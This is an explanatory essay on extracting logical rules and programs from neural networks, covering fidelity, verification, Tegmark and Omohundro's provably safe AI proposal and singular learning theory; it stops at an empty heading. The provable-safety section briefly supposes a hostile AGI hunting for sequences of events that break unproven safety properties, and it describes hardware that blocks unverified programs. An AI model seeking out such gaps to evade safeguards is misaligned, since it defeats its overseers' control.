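# Translating Neural Networks into Formal Logic: Reasons, Methods and Limits

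## Neural networks, logical rules and translation between them

A neural network is a function that turns numbers into other numbers through many small steps of arithmetic. Its settings come from training on examples, not from a programmer. The finished network is a long list of numbers that a computer can run but a person cannot easily follow. Rule extraction derives explicit symbolic rules, automata or programs from such a network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, surveyed 132 methods.

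The list of numbers is already exact, but a criterion used by Ciatto and colleagues explains why someone might still want a more formal version. A notation counts as symbolic if its symbols combine under a grammar, with no fixed limit on length, and if each symbol and each permitted combination has a meaning. An array of network settings has a fixed size, and a single entry usually means very little apart from the others.

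### Units, weights and training

The smallest part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed activation function to produce its output. A positive input raises the sum if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative, and weights further from zero have a larger effect. Many units also add a constant, called the bias, to the sum. The simplest activation function is a threshold: the unit outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set value, and 0 otherwise. Modern networks mostly use functions without a sudden jump, such as the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs 0 for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged.

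Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the output layer gives the answer. The hidden layers between them take inputs from earlier layers and pass outputs to later ones. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A unit with three inputs has four parameters, three weights and one bias, and a large language model has many billions.

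Training sets the network's parameters by gradient descent. The algorithm starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the correct answers for a set of examples and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Because training optimises only for low error, an individual weight need not represent anything a person would recognise.

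### Networks that began as logic

The first mathematical model of a neural network was expressed in logic. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) assumed that a nerve cell either fires or does not, and treated its firing as a proposition, a statement that is either true or false. Their model cell fires when the excitatory signals reaching it exceed its threshold and no inhibitory signal arrives at the same time.

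Their first theorem turns any such network without loops into a formula. For each cell, one lists every set of excitatory inputs whose combined strength exceeds the threshold. The cell fires if every input in at least one of these sets has just fired and no inhibitory input has, which can be written as an OR of ANDs with some NOTs. If an input is itself a cell with inputs, its formula replaces it, and this is repeated until only sensory inputs remain. The second theorem is the converse, that for every formula of this kind there is a network that behaves as the formula describes.

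McCulloch and Pitts illustrated the method with an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if the contact lasts longer. They wrote this as two rules in discrete time. Heat is felt if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. Cold is felt if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They then built the network cell by cell from these rules.

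Loops make the formula harder to write because activity can circulate in them indefinitely, and the formula must then refer to events arbitrarily far in the past. In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, the mathematician Stephen Kleene (1951) studied which events can be detected by such networks and by finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read symbols one at a time and change state by fixed rules. Automata have been a natural target for translation ever since.

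All this concerned networks with fixed wiring. McCulloch and Pitts knew that learning alters a real nervous system. They showed how to replace a network that learns with an equivalent fixed one, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) described a network with largely random connections whose strengths change with experience. He used probability theory instead of symbolic logic because, he argued, logic suits a known wiring diagram and the precise structure of his system was unknown. A network that learns is not built from a formula, so any formula describing it has to be recovered afterwards, if that is possible at all.

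### The rule inside one unit

Even a single threshold unit shows the difficulty. Suppose it has three inputs, A, B and C, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true), with a weight of 1 on each and a threshold of 2. The unit outputs 1 exactly when at least two inputs are true. Written with only "and" and "or", this rule is (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C).

Now let training produce the weights 0.83, 1.12 and 0.97, and leave the threshold at 2.

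| True inputs | Sum with weights 1, 1, 1 | Sum with weights 0.83, 1.12, 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One only | 1 | at most 1.12 |
| A and B | 2 | 1.95 |
| A and C | 2 | 1.80 |
| B and C | 2 | 2.09 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 2.92 |

The new weights differ only slightly from the old ones, but rounding them back to 1 would change the rule. B and C are now the only pair that reaches the threshold, so the rule is "B and C", and A makes no difference. If the threshold were 1.9, the rule would be "B and (A or C)". At 1.5 it would again be "at least two of A, B, C". The rule depends on how the sums of weights compare with the threshold rather than on any single weight, and infinitely many settings of the weights give the same rule.

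With a smooth activation function, a rule can also assign opposite truth values to nearly equal outputs. Suppose the unit applies the logistic function to the sum minus 2. It outputs about 0.49 when A and B are true and about 0.52 when B and C are true, but the rule "B and C" treats the first case as false and the second as true. Whether this loses important information depends on how the next layer uses the outputs. One remedy is to make the function steeper before training. In *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, Al Iqbal (2011) multiplied the function's input by a constant above 100, so that almost every output lies close to 0 or 1.

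With several layers, the rules of the hidden units go into the rules of the output unit, much as in McCulloch and Pitts's theorem. In an example of Al Iqbal's, the output is 1 if X is true, or if Y is false and Z is true. The hidden unit X is true if A is true and B is false, or if A is false and C is true. Putting the rule for X into the output rule gives:

((A and not B) or (not A and C)) or (not Y and Z)

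Y and Z then need the same treatment. Al Iqbal remarked that the final formula would be as hard to understand as the network, so his method ends with logical simplification.

### Forms a translation can take

The formula above belongs to propositional logic, which combines whole statements with AND, OR and NOT. Most extracted rules have this form: if certain conditions hold, then the answer is a certain class. Conditions such as "age is between 30 and 40" handle numerical inputs. Many methods also allow M-of-N rules, which require at least M of N listed conditions. These can be much shorter than the equivalent ANDs and ORs. For example, "at least 5 of these 10 conditions" expands into 252 separate combinations of five. Oblique rules also permit weighted sums as conditions, such as 0.83A + 1.12B + 0.97C ≥ 2. Such a rule can match a unit exactly because it restates the unit's own arithmetic,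 but for the same reason it may explain little.

A decision tree tests conditions through a sequence of questions, where each answer determines the next question. Each path from the first question to a final decision amounts to one if-then rule.

First-order logic adds objects, relations between them and variables. The statement "if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z" covers every family, whereas propositional logic would need a separate rule for every triple of people. Ciatto and colleagues explain that the more a logic can express, the harder it is for a computer to draw conclusions in it, and that some questions in first-order logic cannot be solved by any general method.

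A finite automaton is often a better fit for networks that process sequences. For example, a two-state automaton that switches state whenever it reads a 1 can tell whether a string of any length contains an odd number of 1s. A program can express more than a finite automaton because it can also store and rearrange data. Researchers have begun to recover programs from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) lists several approaches. In one, designers restrict the network before training so that it converts directly into a program. In another, researchers rewrite a trained transformer in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and then isolate a small part that is sufficient for the task. The successes it lists on trained transformers come from small models and from algorithmic or formal-language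 tasks.

### Reading the weights or querying the network

Most surveys of the field still use a classification that Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle proposed in 1995. Its best-known division is by how much a method uses the network's internals. Decompositional methods use the internal parameters to derive a rule for each hidden and output unit, as the table of sums did for one unit, and then combine the rules. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and use it as a teacher. They feed it inputs, record the outputs and fit rules or a decision tree to the results. For the unit with weights 0.83, 1.12 and 0.97, both approaches give the rule "B and C", since a pedagogical method can cover every possible input with eight queries. Eclectic methods are hybrids that use some internal information to guide a learning procedure.

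According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), decompositional methods, which read a network's weights, typically work only on very small networks because the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of input attributes. Many also assume that each unit is effectively on or off, but a unit with a smooth activation function may take values in between.

Pedagogical methods avoid both problems and apply to any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs. However, each query reveals the network's output for only one input. If a network with 30 true-or-false inputs behaves oddly on one of the roughly one billion combinations, a million random queries will almost certainly miss it. Al Iqbal also objected that a pedagogical method relearns what the network has already learned, using outputs that are sometimes wrong, when one could fit a tree to the original data instead. Craven and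 Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* contains part of the answer. As a tree grows, each branch covers fewer of the original examples, but the network can label as many new examples as the method needs.

### Fidelity, accuracy and readability

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted rules give the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share on which they give the correct answer. The two are easy to confuse, but one set of rules can have higher fidelity and lower accuracy than another. Suppose a network has assessed 100 loan applications for which the lender knows the correct answer, yes or no, and two researchers each extract a set of rules from it.

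| | Correct answers | Same answer as the network | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 90 | | |
| Rule set P | 88 | 98 | 40 |
| Rule set Q | 94 | 84 | 2 |

Rule set Q is shorter and more often right than P, but it describes the network less accurately. It gives the correct answer on all ten applications that the network gets wrong, so studying Q would reveal none of these errors. Q is the better choice for a lender who only wants good decisions, but an auditor of the network would learn more from P, despite its 40 rules.

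Accuracy and fidelity also differ in practice. Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from networks that recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The trees were correct on 87.6% of test cases but agreed with the networks on only 85.7%. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that work on extracting rules from tree ensembles, another kind of opaque model, compares methods by predictive performance and neglects fidelity. It also distinguishes internal fidelity, which one can estimate by checking whether the rules and the model give importance to the same inputs. Ordinary fidelity compares only answers, and two systems can give the same answers for different reasons.

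Craven and Shavlik called readability "problematic to measure" and instead counted the questions in a tree and the symbols in those questions. Most later work also relies on size, counting the rules and the conditions per rule. Size is only a rough guide to readability. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, distinguish the simplicity of an explanation from its clarity, meaning freedom from ambiguity. Two short rules that contradict each other, for example, are simple but not clear. Ras et al. also point out that the right degree of simplicity depends partly on the user.

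It is good practice to report a rule set's fidelity and size together. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) does this for a network that sorts linked scientific papers by subject. Its method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while a competing method reached 78.6% with 318, so a larger rule set does not necessarily match the network more closely.

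### Four separate questions

Claims about translating networks into logic often run together four questions that can have different answers for the same network.

A translation always exists for a network that takes a fixed number of true-or-false inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer, because one can list every combination of inputs with its output. With continuous inputs, whether a translation exists depends on the target language. No finite set of rules of the form "this input lies between these two values" can exactly reproduce a slanted boundary such as 0.83A + 1.12B + 0.97C = 2, but an oblique rule, which tests a weighted sum of the inputs, can.

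A logical formula equivalent to a network may exist but be too long to read. The full truth table for 30 true-or-false inputs has more than a billion lines, and whether a short formula could replace it depends on the function the network computes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that extracted programs can degenerate into thousands of unreadable commands, and describes pruning methods meant to prevent this.

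A short translation may be hard to find even when one exists. There may be too many candidates to search, and a set of queries may not include the inputs that would reveal the pattern.

Extracted rules may not match the network. In the three-input example, rounding the weights produced a short rule that was easy to find but wrong on two of the eight inputs. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, requires a rule to hold for every possible input, and a complete set of rules must also determine the output for every input. Fidelity on a test set is much weaker evidence, since it covers only the inputs in that set. Wurm proved that checking whether given rules hold is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU or threshold units. A single counterexample refutes a rule, but no known method can confirm every true rule in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network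 and the rule.

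## Why researchers want a readable formal version of a network

Extracting rules from a network takes work, and checking them takes more. Researchers usually do it for one of four purposes. They may want to let people inspect how the network reaches its decisions, to know how it behaves on untested inputs, to prove that it meets some requirement, or to gain knowledge from what it has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the computations inside trained networks, describes greater assurance about AI behaviour and progress on scientific questions about intelligence as hoped-for benefits of that research. Different purposes need different kinds of translation, and only some need a translation into logic.

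### Inspection

Early AI programs were easy to inspect because they were written as rules. MYCIN, a medical program, identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It drew logical inferences from symbols that people could read, so it could show a doctor each step. But hospitals never used it routinely. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* suggests this was because it was a stand-alone system and its knowledge base took great effort to maintain.

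A network has no such list of steps, and the law sometimes requires an explanation of its decisions. The European Union's data protection regulation asks for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* notes, but "logic" here just means reasoning. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) finds that laws often require explainability without defining the form or detail of the explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) argues that AI systems are not indecipherable black boxes for legal purposes, since a legal explanation may only require finding out whether a decision used some criterion properly. For example, an auditor can check whether an applicant's postcode affected a loan decision by changing the postcode and running the network again, without extracting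 any rules.

Doctors may need to know when an AI system is likely to go wrong and roughly why. Some argue that medical AI needs no explanation because medicine already accepts drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* replies that AI is more like a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because it can fail in ways that its users have to control. Either a short logical rule or a clear description in words would give doctors enough explanation.

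A long logical rule would not help the doctor much. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) points out that conventional rule-based programs are also hard to explain, because they contain so many paths. People want a coherent story that covers the paths, not a list of them. Shortening the account usually makes it less accurate, and *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) expresses this trade-off mathematically. For a system f, let κ_f(δ) be the complexity of the simplest explanation whose error is no greater than δ. If a regulator demands an explanation with error below δ and complexity below k, and k is less than κ_f(δ), nobody can comply. For example, if matching a network on 98% of cases takes at least 40 rules, no ten-rule explanation can reach 98% fidelity.

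### Coverage

Tests only sample a system's behaviour. If a system passes all n independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three million passed tests therefore support a limit of about one failure in a million, and only for inputs from the same source as the tests. A rule such as "refuse every applicant under 18" also covers kinds of applicants that no tester thought of. *NEUROLOGIC*, a method for extracting rules from deep networks, presents this coverage as the main appeal of rules, which its abstract calls "rigorous and globally interpretable".

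*Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021) discusses TrueAllele, a program that helps assess whether a defendant's DNA is present in a mixed sample. American courts have mostly refused to let defendants examine its source code and have relied on studies of its accuracy instead. The legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried defends this practice, except in cases at or beyond the edge of the conditions the studies covered. In those cases, he argues, the manufacturer should either let the defence test the program under the missing condition or hand over the code. Another legal scholar, Nutter, argued in 2019 that the code would be of little use with machine learning, because even the manufacturer can hardly interpret it. The defence could examine a faithful set of extracted rules instead.

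The rules have to be faithful because a rule that covers all inputs is still only a description of the network, which may not follow it on every input. Wurm's result shows how hard it can be to confirm that the network does. Using the rules in place of the network avoids this difficulty.

A claim about all of a network's inputs must be exact, but it does not always require logical notation or a complete translation of the network. "The credit score never falls when income rises and everything else stays the same" is plain English, yet it covers infinitely many inputs, and each pair of inputs either satisfies it or does not. "The network looks for wheels" is just as easy to understand, but it does not determine the network's answer for any particular picture.

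### Proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, a formal statement of what the system must do. Both the system and the specification need an exact meaning. A trained network already has one, so the case for translating it is practical, and translation is not strictly necessary. Tegmark and Omohundro write in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that the inner workings of language models appear "far too messy" for easy formal verification.

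People usually write code as small functions, which a prover can handle one at a time. Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the benefit by counting possible proofs. There are 2^(2n) candidates for a proof that is a string of 2n binary symbols, but only 2^n + 2^n if it splits into two independent proofs of length n. For n = 20, the split reduces the search from about a trillion candidates to about two million. A translation that divides a network's computation into separate parts could make proofs much easier to find.

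Nobody has to read the resulting proof, or even the code. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking one is mechanical, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker only 300 lines long. People do have to understand the specification, because a valid proof of the wrong requirement is useless. Proof therefore depends on formal language much more than inspection does, but the translation can be far too long for anyone to read.

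### Discovery

A network may also have learned something about the world that people would like to know. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, give a small example from the game Connect 4. They trained a network to predict the winner from a board position, then trained a "soft" decision tree using the network's predictions as a guide. In this tree, unlike an ordinary one, each question is a weighted sum of all the inputs, which a logistic function turns into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each final node holds fixed probabilities for the possible answers. The tree was right on 80.60% of test positions, compared with 78.63% for a tree trained without the network.

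Frosst and Hinton displayed the weights of the tree's first question as a picture of the board and saw that the question separated games with pieces on the edges from games with pieces in the centre. They concluded that the two types of game develop differently enough to be worth treating separately.

They reached this conclusion by looking at a picture and stated it in English. The conclusion also did not depend on how the network worked, since the tree imitates the network's answers by entirely different means. For someone who only wants to learn about the game, a finding's accuracy matters more than its fidelity to the network. Formal language is useful when the discovery itself is exact, such as a physical law that people want to calculate with.

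### Learning with a network and deploying code

The most ambitious proposal relies on coverage and proof. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro want to use neural networks for learning but not in the finished product. People would write a specification, and AI would extract what a network has learned into ordinary code and prove that the code meets the specification. People would then deploy the code, and secure hardware would block powerful programs that lack such a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, though they call this expectation controversial.

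In the December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a working example. Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automatic method turned the network into Python code. They then translated the algorithm into Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training set. Addition is an easy case, because everyone agrees on what the program should do and a short program can do it. Extending the approach to powerful AI depends on several further claims.

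Neural networks are better than other software at learning but not at running. Tegmark and Omohundro attribute the power of networks to their "differentiability", not their "inscrutability". Training can follow a slope towards better parameters, which is impossible when searching through all possible Python programs. Once trained, a network is one way of organising a large parallel computation, so they expect that verified software could replace it without losing performance.

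In one sense this is trivially true. A program that carries out the network's multiplications one after another is ordinary software and gives the same answers, but it is no easier to verify than the network. The proposal needs code that is as capable as the network and also organised well enough for a proof, and the advantage of networks in learning does not guarantee that such code exists. Frosst and Hinton's results show that changing the form of a model can be costly:

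| Task | Network | Tree trained with the network's help | Tree trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.21% | 96.76% | 94.45% |
| Printed capital letters | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 81.0% | 78.0% |

The network improved the tree on both tasks, but the tree still made more than four times as many errors as the network. These figures do not refute the proposal, because a general program can do things that a small tree cannot, but they show that expecting equal performance requires evidence for each kind of code.

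Another claim is that AI can perform the extraction, and Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways it could. In the first, an AI writes down what it knows, as a physicist writes down a formula for falling objects. They worry that this may require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, and that the method would then arrive too late to make AGI safe. In the second, another AI studies the network with access to every weight.

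Theory gives some support for studying a network's internals. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that converts a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods for learning a tree from data or queries. The algorithm assumes that the tree's intermediate steps can be read off the network's internal values as weighted sums, which may not hold for a given network. In practice, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports, explanations of network mechanisms are often incomplete and take far more resources to produce for large models, though it regards these as open challenges and not fundamental barriers. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) disputes the claim that deep understanding is impossible, citing the many interpretable features that researchers have found in language models, but accepts that the degree of understanding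 needed for safety may be out of reach. Researchers would also need much more than a list of features to write a program that can replace the model.

In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) was more hopeful. He conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the fraction of its knowledge that can be extracted, so systems close to superintelligence would be very good at turning their knowledge into verified code. He compared cats, which cannot write code, with people, who can write down a modest fraction of what they know.

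Cats and people are weak evidence for a trend, especially since they differ in language as well as intelligence. Human experts also rely on much knowledge that they cannot easily put into words. A more intelligent system might extract more knowledge but a smaller share of its total. For example, if the extractable items rose from 10 out of 100 to 200 out of 10,000, the amount would grow twentyfold but the share would fall from 10% to 2%. The conjecture also doesn't resolve the worry about timing, since extraction would work best once the dangerous system already exists. Tegmark answers that a system can be useful without being put in charge. If the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it rather than put him at the controls.

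Tegmark suggested in 2023 that the task may be smaller than it looks, because most of a large language model's parameters seem to store facts rather than algorithms. One could keep the facts in a database and verify only the algorithms. This works if the two can be separated cleanly. The name of France's capital is clearly a fact, but the ability to recognise a face is harder to classify.

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. They consider it quite easy to state formally that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, but acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is much more complex. They also expect AI to become good at writing verified code, and by 2025 Tegmark had reported success rates of 27% to 82% at this task, depending on the programming language. Others, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who is quoted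 in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubt that a proof about a mathematical model would remain relevant in the physical world.

Finally, Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety requires proof, because passing tests is necessary for safety but does not establish it. They also cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that every statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof can be violated by some sequence of events, which a hostile AGI may find. But the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists if the property always holds, not that anyone can find it or write it down. A proof that lists every state of a machine with 300 bits of memory would need about 10^90 lines, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Failure to find a proof is therefore not evidence of a flaw,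 but it is a reason to build systems whose safety has a short proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro recommend.

### Hinton's objection

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, made the opposing case in a December 2018 interview with *WIRED*, which Swofford and Champod quote. Asked why a network identifies a pedestrian in an image, Hinton replied that if there were simple rules for doing this, it would have been "a solved problem ages ago". He argued that regulators should therefore judge a system by its performance, using experiments to see whether it is biased or kills fewer people than a human driver would. He said that society treats people in much the same way, by watching how they perform.

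Hinton's work with Frosst helps explain this view. They wrote that a network can make reliable decisions by combining "a very large number of weak statistical regularities". Each one shifts the answer only slightly, so no small group of them accounts for a decision. They also observed that nothing in a network distinguishes regularities that are true of the world from accidents of the training data. This is a problem for judging networks by performance, because a test set with the same accidents will not reveal them. Hinton and Frosst still recommended extracting a soft decision tree when it is essential to explain a model's decisions.

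Similar views are common in medicine. *"Just" accuracy?* discusses the philosopher Alex John London's argument that doctors often make opaque decisions and that accuracy matters most. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, says trust should rest on performance, but calls for separate results for relevant groups of patients. By contrast, *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) calls regulation purely by performance a minority view and argues that understandable systems are easier to justify, control and improve. Heather Roff of the University of Cambridge criticised Hinton for leaving the social consequences of technology to regulators. Her criticism concerns the duties of scientists and does not affect the claim about pedestrians.

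The claim about pedestrians is sound for simple rules, since many engineers had worked on the problem and would probably have found one. But there may still be rules to find, and they may be numerous and impossible for people to guess in advance.

Hosang, Omran and colleagues (2015) reported in *Taking a Deeper Look at Pedestrians* that the best existing pedestrian detectors were boosted decision forests, large collections of small decision trees whose weighted votes determine the answer. On the Caltech benchmark of street videos, one such forest missed 34.8% of pedestrians, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, while the best earlier neural network of the type usually used for images missed 37.9%. Hosang and colleagues also showed how to convert the forest into a neural network that gives exactly the same outputs. Each comparison in a tree becomes a unit with a threshold, and further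 layers combine the results.

The rules in these forests were too complicated for anyone to have written by hand, and few people would learn much from reading them. *Filtered Channel Features for Pedestrian Detection* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2015) used detectors built from 4,096 trees. In the basic version, each tree made up to three comparisons between a threshold and a measurement of colour or brightness change in a small patch of the image. A detector could therefore contain up to 12,288 comparisons, using measurements that the learning algorithm selected from about 300,000 possibilities. With ten times as much training data, deeper trees with up to 15 comparisons each cut the miss rate on validation images from 37.0% to 24.7%.

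Networks later achieved lower miss rates. Hosang and colleagues had already reduced the miss rate to 23.3% with a larger network. In *To Boost or Not to Boost?*, Ohn-Bar and Trivedi (2017) reduced the miss rate of boosted trees to 9.71%, which matched the deep networks of the time, but concluded that such trees have a limited capacity to model the data. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) lists networks with miss rates of 5.0% to 6.2%, though the studies may not be strictly comparable. The earlier success of explicit rules therefore does not show that they can match the best current networks.

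Even with a perfect set of rules for pedestrians, researchers could not prove that a detector finds every pedestrian without a formal specification of which arrays of pixels show one. A program that applied this specification would already be a perfect detector. Researchers can still prove narrower properties, such as that a slight change in brightness never alters the answer. The full plan to deploy verified code is better suited to tasks like addition, where people can say exactly what they want without knowing how to compute it.

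## Why learning depends on small changes having small effects

The plan to train a network and then deploy code assumes that networks are much easier to train than programs. The usual explanation is that a slight change to a network's weights changes its outputs only slightly, whereas a slight change to a program can alter everything it does. The gradual response of networks also makes it hard to say which program, if any, a set of weights represents.

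### What gradient descent requires

Let w stand for all of a network's parameters and L(w) for its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent repeats one update:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L(w) is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as its parameter increases. A training step decreases the parameters with positive slopes and increases those with negative slopes, and the step size η sets how far they move.

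With a small step size η, the update changes the loss by about −η‖∇L(w)‖², where ‖∇L(w)‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. The update therefore lowers the loss unless every slope is zero. This estimate uses the slopes at the starting point, so it fails if they change too much during the step. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, any step size below 2/K still lowers the loss.

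The loss therefore needs slopes that change gradually and are not zero while there is still something to learn. An occasional kink does little harm. ReLU changes slope abruptly at zero, but its slope is 1 for every positive sum, and networks that use it train well. A threshold function is worse because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined.

Suppose a single unit has input 1, weight 0.9 and threshold 1, and should output 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 1. The table compares a hard threshold unit with a smooth one that applies the logistic function to the weighted sum minus 1.

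| | Hard unit | Smooth unit |
|---|---|---|
| Output with weight 0.9 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 0.138 |
| Slope of the loss | 0 | −0.131 |
| Weight after one update | 0.9 | 1.031 |
| Output after one update | 0 | 0.508 |
| Loss after one update | 0.5 | 0.121 |

The hard unit is completely wrong and only 0.1 short of its threshold, but its slope is zero, so the update doesn't change it. The smooth unit's slope is (0.475 − 1) × 0.475 × (1 − 0.475), or about −0.131. This is negative, so a larger weight would lower the loss. The estimate above predicts that the loss will fall by 0.131², or 0.0171, and it actually falls by 0.0166.

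The new weight of 1.031 would also work in the hard unit, since it exceeds the threshold of 1. In this example, smoothness helps to find the weight but is not needed to use it.

Trial and error would work just as well for a network with one weight, but testing a small change to each of a million weights separately takes about a million runs of the network. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, finds all million slopes with about as much computation as a few runs. In a network of hard units, most of the separate tests would also show no change in the output, because a small change to one weight rarely carries a unit across its threshold.

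### Programs have no slopes

A program might refuse a loan if the applicant's age is below 18. Changing "below" to "above" alters one symbol but reverses the decision for everyone who is not exactly 18. There is no comparison halfway between the two, so the error has no slope to follow from one to the other. Testing both versions shows which is better but gives little indication of what to try next.

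Without such guidance, the number of candidates soon becomes unmanageable. Suppose a circuit has four wires and five logic gates. Each gate reads two wires, applies one of five operations and writes the result to a wire, which gives 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 320 possibilities. Five gates give 320⁵, or about 3.4 trillion circuits. A computer that tests a million circuits a second would need 39 days to try them all. With five wires and eight gates, it would need more than 700 million years.

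Practical program search methods avoid trying every candidate. They can rule out many at once by reasoning about them, or use a score that rewards partial success. The explosion in the number of candidates is therefore an argument only against blind search through discrete programs.

### The missing boundary between programs

Some interpretability researchers suspect that deep learning works because training finds something like a program, built from simple parts that each handle only a few inputs. If they are right, translating a network means recovering a program it already contains. But the smoothness that makes learning possible also makes it hard to say what it means for a network to contain a program.

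Different programs can produce the same answers. For example, a table of stored sums and a method that adds by carrying digits can agree on every pair of numbers in the table. To tell which one a network has learned, we have to look at its parameters as well as its outputs. An obvious idea is to divide the space of possible parameter settings into regions, so that every setting in one region counts as program A and every setting in another counts as program B.

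Suppose one parameter setting clearly implements A, another clearly implements B, and A has a subroutine that B lacks. As the parameters move gradually from the first setting to the second, the network's outputs also change gradually, with no jump that could mark the loss of the subroutine. Any dividing line between A and B therefore seems arbitrary.

In the hard version of the three-input unit with weights 0.83, 1.12 and 0.97 and threshold 2, raising the first weight past 0.88 changes the rule at once from "B and C" to "B and (A or C)". In the smooth version, raising that weight from 0.83 to 0.93 only moves the output from 0.488 to 0.512 when only A and B are on. Treating outputs above 0.5 as true would be arbitrary unless a later step makes a decision at exactly 0.5.

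A sudden change in a network's abilities may result from gradual changes inside it. Induction heads, for example, are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many of these heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced a sharp improvement. We could not determine when any one part became an induction head from the date the ability appeared.

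This argument is weaker than it may sound. Orange shades into red without a sharp boundary, but most oranges and tomatoes are easy to tell apart by color. Similarly, if training usually ends far from the border between regions, a vague border causes little trouble. The argument also assumes that a change of mechanism must cause a jump in the outputs, which is not always true.

### Degenerate parameters

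Suppose one unit carries out the extra subroutine. Its contribution to the output is a × g(bx), where x is the input, b is the weight on the way in, g is the activation function and a is the weight on the way out. Changing b changes the output if a is even slightly different from zero, but has no effect when a is exactly zero, because the unit then contributes nothing. The output changes smoothly as a passes through zero, but the structure of the network changes exactly at a = 0.

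A point in parameter space is degenerate if the parameters can move away from it in some direction without changing the outputs, at least to a first approximation. Degenerate points could provide the landmarks that a smooth space otherwise lacks. Training rarely lands exactly on one, so a useful theory must also describe the points nearby.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, does this with a number called the local learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the point in question. Then

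λ = −lim log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)] as ε approaches zero.

The coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of good settings, those with a loss of at most ε, shrinks as ε falls. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc with area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. If w₂ has no effect and the loss is just w₁², the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Halving ε then reduces the area only to about 71% of what it was, so λ is 1/2. Without degeneracy, λ is half the number of parameters, and degeneracy makes it smaller.

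The coefficient matters most for a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every region of the space rather than following a path through it. When two solutions fit n examples equally well, the one with the lower coefficient is more probable by a factor of roughly n raised to the difference between the coefficients. With coefficients of 10 and 12 and 1,000 examples, the first solution is about a million times more probable, ignoring smaller terms. A Bayesian learner can therefore assign more probability to one mechanism than to another even if both give the same answers.

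### What singular learning theory has shown

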